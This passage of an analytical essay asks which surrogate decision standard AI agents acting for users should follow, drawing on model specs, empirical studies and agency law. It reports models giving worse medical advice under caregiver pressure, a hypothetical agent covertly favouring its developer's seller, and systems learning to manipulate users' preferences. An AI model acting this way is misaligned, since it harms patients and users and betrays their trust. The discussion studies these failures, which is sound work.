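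Gabriel is more sympathetic to interests. He thinks most people agree on the main elements of well-being, such as health, security, relationships and autonomy, and he treats damage to them as a rough limit on what AI systems may do. But theft might be in a user's interest and still be wrong. He therefore prefers to build AI systems around "values", meaning moral beliefs about what is right rather than whatever a particular person cares about. Such principles can combine the user's direction with fixed limits. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people do as they wish unless they harm someone else.

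The list does not help much when what a person wanted in the past conflicts with what they want now. Margo's document refusing treatment was an instruction, and her pleasure in painting reveals a preference, but they come from different periods of her life. Gabriel also focuses mainly on one person using one system, which leaves out cases such as a daughter asking an assistant about her father's care.

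### Claude's constitution

Anthropic, which develops Claude, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, both publish rules for their models that combine several of Gabriel's answers. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) appeared on January 21, 2026. The company uses it in training and wrote it mainly for the model to read. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude to pay attention to five things when it helps a user:

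- what she is asking for, which Claude should take neither too literally nor too liberally
- the goal behind her request
- standards she would expect Claude to meet without mentioning them
- her right to make decisions about her own life
- her well-being, including her long-term flourishing

A programmer who asks Claude to fix a bug, for instance, probably wants the whole program to work and would be annoyed to have it rewritten in another language. Claude should tell him about other bugs it notices, but need not fix them. Anthropic warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask if a request is genuinely ambiguous. This is a sensible precaution against the danger Flynn saw in Szmukler's appeal to a person's deeper will.

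Anthropic does not want Claude to flatter users or encourage them to depend on it when this is bad for them. Dependence is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other people to turn to. Anthropic therefore partly defines a user's welfare by what she would approve of after thinking about it, which makes welfare close to an informed preference.

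When autonomy and welfare conflict, autonomy usually prevails. Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives "even if this potentially means harming themselves or their interests". If a user plans something legal but very dangerous, Claude may express concern but should accept that the decision is the user's. But Claude should take more care where users are likely to be vulnerable, and should not take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even if asked. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does unasked, just as a financial adviser is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative than for doing so on the client's orders.

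Anthropic's guidance for Claude, like section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act, is mostly a list of considerations to weigh. Anthropic prefers good judgment to strict rules because rules cannot anticipate every situation, but it admits that judgment is less predictable. Series's criticism of English judges also applies to Claude, because how much a user's wishes count may depend on how a particular version of the model turned out in training.

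### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI relies more on an order of authority. Its post *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 25, 2026) describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions. Hard rules come first, such as those against contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, and nobody outside the company can change them. Within those rules, developers who build products on the model can give it instructions, and so can users. Everything else is a default that applies until somebody asks for something different.

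OpenAI does not want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on their own view of what is good for society. It cites human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons. For example, if a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first asking the user to justify the idea. OpenAI still considers users' welfare when it sets hard rules and defaults. It also says it intends to optimize answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good.

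OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its February 12 version, referred more directly to a user's best interests. It said the assistant could "politely push back" when a request ran counter to those interests, which is different from refusing. Both companies thus take much the same approach to adults' choices about their own lives. The model may voice a concern, and then it should usually help. This is closer to the UN committee's idea of a supporter than to a guardian using best interests. But a supporter has no hard rules from a company to enforce, and the person can dismiss a supporter who ignores her.

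OpenAI's defaults are the model's "best guess" at what someone wants when they haven't said. A model may change its tone because of hints in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness or objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. Courts similarly demanded clearer evidence of a patient's wishes before allowing more serious decisions. OpenAI recommends that agents keep their actions in proportion to the task, prefer reversible ones and avoid bad surprises. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 27, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to clean up his desktop.

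OpenAI revises the Spec often. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 18 update that clarified how models should treat teenagers and respond to false premises.

American medical ethics ranks substituted judgment above best interests, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ranks a person's values against her welfare in this way. OpenAI ranks instructions by who gives them, and Anthropic asks its assistant to balance values and welfare. This matters little for a user with capacity. If Ruth at sixty had asked either company's assistant to set up a monthly gift of 300, it should have done so. But rules requiring an assistant to respect her decision are much less useful now that she says yes to both the charity and the garden.

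Anthropic distinguishes "principals", whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from other people, whose interests it should consider. If Ruth's nephew is the one typing, he would be the principal and Ruth would be one of the other people. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but will not break the safety codes that protect others, so Ruth's welfare would have some protection. But this arrangement has no obvious place for what she would have chosen, which is where a surrogate using substituted judgment would start.

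### Does advice change with the patient's values?

Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always follow the rules as intended. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 changed their medical advice when a patient stated her values. Each model received two case descriptions based on real health workers' notes, one about someone having chemotherapy and the other about someone with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added one of twelve statements, for example that quality of life mattered more to the patient than length of life, or noted that the patient had stated no preference. The model then recommended treatment and rated from 1 to 5 how aggressive its recommendation was.

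The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Basu calls this 3 to 7 percent of the maximum possible shift, but the maximum is four points, so the correct range is about 13 to 27 percent. DeepSeek-R1's ratings always moved in the direction the patient's values implied. Claude's and GPT-5.2's did so 75 percent of the time, and Gemini's did so 62.5 percent of the time.

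It is hard to know how large the shift should have been. Chest discomfort probably needs investigating whatever the patient thinks about quality of life, so a model that kept its advice the same may have been right. Claude and Gemini also started with an average rating of 2, which left them little room to become more cautious. Basu used only two cases, ran each combination once and let the models rate their own advice, so the results are a weak basis for ranking the models. They still suggest that an assistant's claim to have considered someone's values is poor evidence that those values affected its recommendation.

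When no patient preference was given, GPT-5.2's average rating was 3.5, well above Claude's and Gemini's. A patient who never mentions her values may therefore get advice that reflects the assumptions of whichever model her doctor uses. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering did not help, and slightly reduced the average shift. None of the six prompt changes Basu tried made a statistically significant difference.

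### When a caregiver asks for worse care

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra and colleagues, October 2026) is much larger, with 450 invented cases based on clinical guidance, split evenly between older adults, children and animals. In each case, a simulated caregiver asks a model for advice and then continues the conversation for up to five turns. The patient's condition stays the same, but the caregiver's messages come in 13 versions. In three of them, the caregiver asks neutrally, requests the care that the guidance supports, or requests a worse alternative. In the other ten, the caregiver adopts one of five manners, such as seeking approval, expressing fear or stressing practical limits, either with or without a request for the worse alternative.

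Most models gave good advice at first. Mishra and colleagues then counted how often a model that had initially answered a case well gave inappropriate advice by the fifth turn.

| Model | Appropriate first answer to a neutral question | Inappropriate advice by turn five, neutral caregiver | Inappropriate advice by turn five, caregiver wants worse care |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.4% | 3.9% | 33.9% |
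| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.1% | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90.9% | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.7% | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 88.0% | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 74.4% | 40.8% | 74.9% |

The caregiver's manner alone added only 2 to 7 percentage points to the neutral failure rate. The caregiver's request mattered far more, particularly after the first reply. When a caregiver wanted worse care, Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate rose from 7.1 percent in its first answer to 42 percent after one follow-up. Adding practical limits, such as a lack of time or money, to a bad request raised failure rates most. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 33.9 to 65.2 percent. Such limits may be a good reason to look for a different plan, but the models often accepted one that was bad for the patient.

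These percentages probably overstate the effect. Another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the answers, and two medical trainees checked a sample of 60 conversations. In a matched part of that sample, a request for worse care raised the failure rate by 20 and 17 percentage points according to the trainees, but by 47 according to the automatic judge. The trainees still saw a clear effect, but the exact figures and the ranking of models are less certain, especially since GPT-5.6 Luna also wrote the caregivers' messages.

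The comparison most relevant to surrogates used 112 of the cases about older adults. In one version the patient asked for the worse care herself, and in the other her adult child asked for it. Inappropriate advice rose above the neutral rate by 35.4 percentage points when the patient asked and by 33.4 points when the child did. The 2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

For a surrogate, it matters a great deal whether the patient or the caregiver wants the worse care, but the study does not capture this difference well, because it counts clinically worse care as a failure in both cases. Some of the failures with patients may therefore have been cases in which a model respected the patient's own choice. This would not explain a failure when a son is asking, unless he is reporting what his mother wants. The models seldom asked about the patient's wishes or suggested checking them.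 When caregivers wanted worse care, the models did so in 12.6 percent of their first inappropriate replies, and in 17.5 percent of final replies when their advice stayed appropriate to the end.

The models may have failed because they treat a caregiver's request like a user's decision about her own life, objecting and then helping. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered acid-suppressing medicine that a baby did not need, while explaining the clinical objections. Such deference would be reasonable if an adult were choosing for herself, but here the caregiver was choosing for a baby. This explanation is a guess, because Mishra and colleagues did not establish why the models failed.

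Telling the models to put the patient first helped somewhat. In cases about children where the caregiver had a specified manner and also asked for worse care, it reduced Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7 to 42.1 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 40.1 to 32.4 percent. It made much less difference to Qwen 3 8B. A hospital or a company that builds an app for caregivers could easily add such an instruction, but should not expect it to solve the problem.

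### Developers' own tests, and agents that act for weeks

OpenAI also tests its models against its own rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Spec as possible with a few examples of each rule. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, though it attributes a small part of this to judging older models by rules written after their release. Such tests can check whether a model flatters users or ignores their instructions, but not whether users end up better off or whether the rules were good to begin with.

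All of these tests are a limited guide to agents that act for someone over weeks. Basu and Mishra's team measured advice, which a person can ignore, whereas an agent that pays bills may carry out a bad decision before anyone sees it. Mishra's conversations ended after at most five turns. Failures accumulated until then, but the largest increase came at the second turn, so it would be a mistake to extend the trend to a month of daily instructions. An agent with a long record of someone's choices might do better than these models, because it could notice that a request was out of character.

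The simulated caregivers also wanted the same thing throughout. Over several weeks, a real user may change her mind, fall ill or become confused, and the agent may influence what she wants through the options it shows her. Suppose an agent managed Ruth's account as her dementia progressed, while her nephew suggested every week that she stop giving to charity. A useful test would simulate the whole period and record whether the agent noticed that her answers had become inconsistent, asked her questions in a way she could follow, and treated her nephew's suggestions as her own wishes.

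The researchers would then have to choose a standard for deciding which of the agent's payments counted as mistakes. Mishra and colleagues could score medical advice against clinical guidance, but no such guidance exists for Ruth's 300 a month.

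## 2024 to 2026: which standard an AI agent acting for someone should follow

Anyone who builds or tests an AI agent that pays Ruth's bills has to decide what would count as a mistake with her 300 a month. The standards for surrogates are an obvious place to start, but they come largely from cases in which the patient could not answer. Most people who use an AI agent have capacity and can reply to a question within minutes, so the agent can usually ask where a surrogate would have to guess. Users can also correct the agent, limit what it may do or stop using it.

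Other differences make an agent riskier than a surrogate. It may talk to its user every day and gradually change what she wants, which nobody can do to an unconscious patient. The company that runs it has its own interests. Like a preference predictor, it can also repeat one mistake across many people. If it has a million users and wrongly cancels the regular gifts of 1 percent of them, the mistake affects 10,000 users.

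Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work on software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more hopeful, because software may be easier to monitor than a person and an AI agent often has to work through interfaces that other companies control. Ruth's bank, for example, could refuse any payment above 300, whatever her agent had inferred about her generosity. This limit would prevent large errors, but it would not settle whether the 300 should go to the charity.

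### Carrying out the user's values

The case for substituted judgment is that the user is spending her own money on her own life. She wants an agent to act as she would, without her having to explain every detail. Agency law, which governs people who act for others, already works much like this. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that a human agent may do what his principal (the person he acts for) tells him to do and whatever he reasonably understands the task to require. If he may spend up to $100 on sending a document overnight, he can choose a $95 courier over the $75 post office if he has reason to think the courier is more reliable. If he spends $150, he may have to pay the extra $50 himself. To fill the gaps in his instructions, he has to consider what his principal would want, which is substituted judgment on a small scale.

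A human agent must also be loyal to the person he acts for. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that looks for an item costing less than $500. It finds one for $425 but buys another for $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. The user stays within her budget and may never learn about the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach his duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai argue that the usual training aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness do not rule out such conduct, so developers should add loyalty to them.

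An agent with years of someone's messages and payments may know her habits better than her relatives do, but acting on her habits is not the same as acting on a decision she has made. Dworkin made this objection to surrogates who speak for people with dementia, and it is stronger when the user is well and the agent can ask her on her phone. Her record will also include things she does every week but would like to stop doing.

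### Looking after the user

The case for a best-interests standard is strongest when a user may not be in their usual state of mind. Daniel, the man with bipolar disorder who gave away his children's savings, might tell an agent at three in the morning to send the rest to a neighbor. An agent that only followed instructions would send the money within seconds, while one with a duty of care would at least delay the payment and contact the friends he had named when he was well.

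Several writers would base this duty on the law of fiduciaries, people who must put someone else's interests ahead of their own. Lawyers, surgeons and investment managers often have such a duty. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that conversational agents should meet a similar standard, because people consult them about their mental health and money and give them so much private information.

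*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) places the duty on the developer instead of the software. The developer decides how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes. Users cannot inspect these choices, and become more dependent on them as they share more about themselves. Lange accepts that power over a user's interests is not enough to make a company her fiduciary, since employers have such power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. The company must also have undertaken to act for her. In his view it does this by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned for her interests, which invites her to rely on it. The duty would cover a general-purpose assistant once a user had relied on it for months, customized it and trusted it with personal information.

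Lange derives four duties from this relationship: loyalty, care, good faith and candor. They would affect how a company optimizes for engagement, how it monitors harm across all its users and what it tells them before making important changes. A company could breach these duties without harming anyone, just as a trustee who gambles with a client's savings does wrong even if the bet pays off. The monitoring is particularly useful because it can reveal that what looks like bad luck in one household is a mistake affecting thousands.

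This is a good argument against conflicts of interest, but it does not show that an agent should follow best interests in the sense guardians use. A duty of loyalty settles whose interests come first, but not what those interests are or whether the person may act against them. A lawyer who thinks a client should accept a settlement must tell her so, but the decision is still hers. A loyal agent could likewise believe that the garden would be better for Ruth and still pay the charity.

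The main objection to going further is that a company would then judge what is good for its users. It could easily convince itself that people benefit from spending more time with its product. Even an honest company would apply its own idea of a good life to millions of people who disagree about what a good life is. Lange's version mostly avoids this problem because it restrains the developer and gives it no new power to overrule anyone.

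### Helping the user decide

Under a standard of will and preferences, the agent's main job is to help the user make her own decision. It could explain the options in short sentences, repeat them as often as she liked and carry out her choice. Human supporters get tired, and some people have nobody to ask. Sim and colleagues note that longer lives and smaller families are making human proxies scarcer.

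Developers have built tools of this kind for disabled people. *Technologies to Support Self-determination for People with Intellectual Disability and ASD* (2025) cites earlier research that found greater self-confidence, self-esteem and quality of life among people who used assistive technology. Most of that technology helped with everyday activities or social skills. The paper describes a digital assistant called "It's my life! I choose it", designed to help people set goals and plan their futures. This is closer to what Anna did for Tom when he was deciding whether to move out.

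People may welcome such help without wanting the software to act for them. In *Supporting Allyship in Virtual Collaboration with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), participants considered a scenario about Riley, a disabled employee who posts that she might forget to update a draft. They were generally comfortable with an AI system reminding her, but more hesitant about it contacting her teammates or scheduling a joint work session, because this involved other people and might commit her to help she did not want that day. One participant said, "I would want the control to be with the person that's needing the help". Participants also did not want a saved preference to count as permission every time. Their views support having an agent ask again before it involves anyone else, but the scenarios were imagined and set at work, and people might feel differently about an agent paying their electricity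 bill.

The risks also depend on how much support a person needs. *Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (2026), a study of generative AI and cognitive impairment, found that people with mild impairment could more easily act directly on a system's suggestions, so they risked relying on it too much. Caregivers of people with severe impairment tended to check the suggestions first and turn them into simpler instructions. This protected users from acting automatically on bad advice, but it moved the decision from the user to the caregiver. A developer who saw fewer problems among severely impaired users might conclude that the system suited them, when they were hardly using it.

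The main problem with this standard is that the agent, like the human interpreters Skowron described, helps create the wishes it then follows. The standard also gives little guidance when the user cannot be reached. And many people want an agent because they want to make fewer decisions.

### Norms for the role of assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) questions an assumption behind much of this debate, that an AI system serves someone well by satisfying her preferences as fully as possible. Developers often represent preferences as a reward, a single number that the system tries to maximize. This can work for buying groceries, because shoppers usually know how much extra they would pay for better quality. But a single number requires an exchange rate between any two goods. Ruth may have no such rate between generosity and afternoons in a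 garden, in which case an agent that calculated one would be inventing it.

Preferences also depend on the setting and change over time. Even if Ruth always picks the cheapest train, she may not want the cheapest care home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider aiming for what a user would want if she were better informed, which is close to substituted judgment. They think this helps when she has learned something new, but not when her values have changed, because neither the old values nor the new ones are necessarily better informed.

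Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and they sketch what these might be for a general-purpose assistant. A good assistant does not assume that it knows what its user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending that one is better. It recognizes that her values can matter more than her immediate request, and it does not manipulate her or stop her from changing those values. It also respects other people, so it may refuse to help her harm them. They argue that developers already train models partly in this way. The people who rate a model's answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or truthful, rather than whether they would personally enjoy it.

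This is a more convincing description of good help than any single surrogate standard, at least for a user with capacity. It allows an agent to be loyal about prices, careful about a midnight transfer and neutral about whether someone should change careers. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to agree on the exact norms, and Dworkin's supporters would write different norms for dementia than Dresser's would. The assistant's role also changes when a user loses capacity. It can no longer help Ruth make an informed choice about the charity if she cannot understand what the charity is. Someone then has to act as her surrogate, and people still disagree about which standard a surrogate should follow.

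### Agents that change what their users want

An agent that follows its user's preferences has to decide which ones to follow if they change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Her original request resembles an advance directive, except that she still has capacity and can presumably cancel it.

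The case becomes more troubling if developers have trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction. It may learn that calming her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start, and she approves of what the assistant did only because it changed her.

Carroll and colleagues show how this can happen with a simple calculation. A system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He dislikes them at first and rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than the system would get by leaving him alone. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him, even though he never wanted to be converted.

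Looking less far ahead would remove this particular incentive, because in the first two steps the system gains nothing. But it can create others. A system that considers only the next click will offer clickbait, whereas one that looked further ahead would take account of the trust it was losing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible targets for an AI system and found that each either permitted undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. Six of them differ in whose judgment counts:

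| Whose judgment the system tries to satisfy | Why this is attractive | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user as she was at the start | The system gains nothing by changing her standards | It may hold her to values she has outgrown, or lead her into a life she now dislikes |
| The user at each moment | She is the one living through that moment | It may change her into someone easier to please |
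| The user at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Any influence is acceptable if she ends up approving |
| The user as she would have become without the system | Her values can develop naturally | It cannot help her improve on that development, and may still influence her badly |
| One version of the user, such as a better-informed one | The system can correct her mistakes | Somebody has to choose the version |
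| Every version she could become | The system acts only if none of them would be worse off than if it had done nothing | It may never be able to act |

One of the other two targets is to satisfy the user at each moment without changing how her preferences would have developed, but this may rule out almost every action. The other is to consider only the immediate result of each action, which leads to the clickbait problem.

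An agent that served Ruth as she was at the start would keep paying the charity, roughly as Dworkin's argument from welfare recommends. An agent that served her as she was at each moment would be closer to Dresser's view and might choose the garden. But it would also have an incentive to stop mentioning the charity, because Ruth would be easier to satisfy if she forgot her commitment than if she felt torn about it. Dresser was writing about patients changed by illness, which is different from a case where the agent hastens the change.

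Under the most cautious target, the agent should do nothing, because Ruth's past and present selves disagree about the money. Oddly, whether the charity gets her gift would then depend on the technical detail of how it is paid. The gift would continue if her bank sends it automatically, but stop if the agent makes each payment itself.

These examples show what a system would have an incentive to do, not how often real agents do it. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change even though they have no complete theory of how to do it. But an AI agent, unlike a friend, may be trained on millions of conversations to find whatever wins approval.

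### What the law requires when a principal loses capacity

A power of attorney authorizes one person, the agent, to act for another, the principal. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (NCCUSL, now the Uniform Law Commission, 2006) is a model law for American states that covers money and property but not health care. A power is "durable" if it continues after the principal loses capacity. Under the Commission's earlier model, a power was durable only if the document said so. Under the 2006 act, it is durable unless the document says otherwise, on the assumption that most people want their chosen agent to carry on and spare them a guardianship. Under a power that is not durable, the agent's authority ends when the principal loses capacity, but anything he does in good faith before he finds out still binds her.

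Under section 114, an agent must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as he actually knows them, and otherwise act in her best interest, which is the usual American order of standards applied to money. He must also act in good faith and stay within the authority she gave him. Unless the power of attorney provides otherwise, he must be loyal, avoid conflicts of interest, take reasonable care and keep records. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) adopts the same order but makes record-keeping compulsory.

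Gifts have a stricter rule because an agent can use them to empty an account. General authority over a principal's finances does not include authority to give her money away, which she has to grant expressly. The drafters drew on a national survey of probate and elder law specialists by the Joint Editorial Board for Uniform Trust and Estate Acts, in which more than 70 percent supported such a requirement. So Ruth's agent could lack the power to continue her gifts even if everyone knew she would want them to continue.

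In England, an attorney's gifts must be in the person's best interests. *Giving gifts*, the Office of the Public Guardian's guidance for people who manage someone else's money, makes clear that this is different from asking what the person would have decided. The attorney must consider her present and future needs, her past habit of giving and whether she can afford the gift. She can record a preference, which he must consider but need not follow, but she cannot give him the power to make gifts the law does not allow by instructing him in advance to make them.

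The guidance is also stricter than the Mental Capacity Act on Ruth's monthly gift. It requires an attorney's gifts to charity to fall on a customary occasion, such as a birthday or religious festival. Section 12 of the act attaches that condition only to gifts to family and friends, and the guidance does not apply it to charitable gifts by court-appointed deputies. A cautious attorney would ask the Court of Protection before sending 300 every month.

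Software cannot hold this kind of authority. The American model requires an agent to be a "person", which can be an individual, a company or another legal entity. Dalton Powell explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Riedl and Desai add that a human agent agrees to serve and may have to pay for mistakes, while a program can do neither. They therefore use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, rather than applying it directly to software.

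This leaves two realistic arrangements. Ruth could give a durable power of attorney to a friend, who would use the software and be responsible for what it did. Or she could appoint the company that runs the agent, if it accepted and local law allowed it. The company would owe her the duties that Lange wants, but it would have to manage its conflicts of interest when she could no longer notice them. A friend is usually the better choice, though some people have no friend who could do it.

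Under the model act, a person lacks capacity through an impairment only if she cannot manage her affairs "even with the use of technological assistance", a condition that could matter more as AI agents improve. A woman who can handle her money when an agent explains each bill may keep her legal authority for longer. But if she approves whatever the agent proposes, the agent is managing her affairs, and a doctor who sees only her orderly accounts may not notice.

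### When it pays to ask

An agent could ask its user about everything, but she would soon regret having one. Let p be the probability that the agent's best guess matches what she wants, L the loss if the guess is wrong, and c the cost of asking, including the interruption. If the agent acts without asking, its expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If it asks and she gives a reliable answer, the cost is c. So it should ask when

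(1 − p) × L > c

Suppose the charity Ruth supports merges with a larger one while she is still well. Her agent is 82 percent sure that she would want to support the new organization. A wrong guess would be as bad for her as losing 200, and being asked would be as bad as losing 5. With p = 0.82, L = 200 and c = 5, the expected loss from acting without asking is 0.18 × 200 = 36, far more than 5, so the agent should ask. It would have to be more than 97.5 percent sure to act without asking. If it were equally sure which light bulb to buy her, and a mistake would be only as bad as losing 20, the expected loss would be 3.60, less than 5, so it should buy the bulb without asking.

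The formula assumes that Ruth's answer is right. If q is the probability that her answer reflects what she wants, the expected loss from asking is c + (1 − q) × L, so the agent should ask only when (q − p) × L > c. With q = 0.95, the left side is 26 and the agent should still ask, but with q = 0.84 it is only 4 and the agent should not. Taken literally, this means an agent should stop consulting people once dementia has made their answers unreliable, as institutions have often done. But a person can have a claim to be asked about her own life even if the agent learns little from her reply.

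The formula also leaves out the effects of asking. The wording of a question can change the answer, and someone who gets thirty questions a day will start approving them without reading. But one answer may settle a year's payments, which makes asking more valuable than the calculation for a single month suggests. The agent estimates p itself and may be overconfident. The formula also covers only one user at a time, while a company that gives a million users the same default at 82 percent accuracy will get it wrong for 180,000 of them.

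The most serious gap is that the formula doesn't specify which standard to use in measuring L. If Ruth's agent wrongly stops the gift, the loss may be large when measured by her values and zero when measured by her present enjoyment. Someone has to choose a standard before calculating L, so the formula cannot be used to choose between standards.

### Ruth's gift in four stages

Suppose Ruth began using an AI agent at sixty, long before her dementia, and told it to send 300 to her charity on the first of every month. While she is well, the agent should do that. Substituted judgment and the standard of will and preferences both support it, and a fiduciary who thought she should spend the money on herself could at most tell her so. If the agent's provider has a deal with a rival charity, loyalty requires the agent to ignore that deal. If a large bill would leave her account empty, the agent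 should warn her before it pays.

Her instruction does not cover the merger. Since she is reachable, the agent should ask her what to do and hold that month's payment until she replies. It should describe what the new charity does and offer to continue, stop or look for an alternative, recommending one only if she wants a recommendation. It might also ask what to do if something similar happens while she is away, and whether she has thought about what should happen to the gift if she becomes ill. This short conversation would spare her surrogate much of the difficulty later.

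Suppose the merger happens while she is on a ship for three weeks with no connection. The agent cannot ask her, so it must weigh the risk of a wrong guess against the harm from waiting. A charity can usually accept a gift three weeks late, so the agent should keep the money in her account and tell her when she returns. If her home insurance were about to lapse, waiting could be very expensive, and the agent should renew it on the terms she had chosen before. Substituted judgment is most useful in cases like the insurance renewal, where delay does real damage and the user can soon check the result. If the charity launched an emergency appeal, the agent should not send an extra 300 merely because she had often responded to appeals. The American rule that authority to make gifts must be express makes sense for software too.

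A longer absence would need a human agent. The model act treats someone as incapacitated if she cannot manage her affairs and is missing, detained or unable to return to the United States, but not if she is only on holiday at sea. In the first case, a friend with a durable power of attorney could take over.

Years later, Ruth starts asking the agent the same question several times a day. She says yes when it asks whether to keep giving, and yes again when it asks whether to save the money for a room with a garden. The agent should not conclude on its own that she has lost capacity, because she might be grieving, briefly ill or confused by the way it asks. It should keep following her instruction, raise the concern with her and contact the person she chose for this purpose. Under the model act, she can name in advance who decides whether she has lost capacity. If she has named nobody, a physician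 can decide.

Once that person confirms that Ruth can no longer decide about the gift, the agent should hold the 300 until somebody with legal authority gives it instructions. The money can then still go to the charity or pay for the room, whereas a completed gift probably could not be recovered. Holding the money departs from her instruction, but only briefly, and she gave that instruction when the gift did not reduce her comfort.

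The friend who holds Ruth's power of attorney then has to decide whether to continue the gift. Under the American model, if she expressly authorized gifts, he must first follow any of her reasonable expectations that he knows about. If she told the AI agent that the gift should continue even if she needed the money for care, he knows what she expected. If she only set up a payment, he has to work out whether she expected it to continue once she had dementia. In England he would have to decide whether the gift is in her best interests, giving weight to her forty years of generosity and to how she feels in a garden.

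The agent can still help him by finding what Ruth wrote about the charity and working out what the room would cost. It can also show her both options, as a human supporter would, as long as somebody checks that it is not steering her. If her nephew, who expects to inherit, tells it to stop the gift, it should pass his message to the friend and leave the money where it is.
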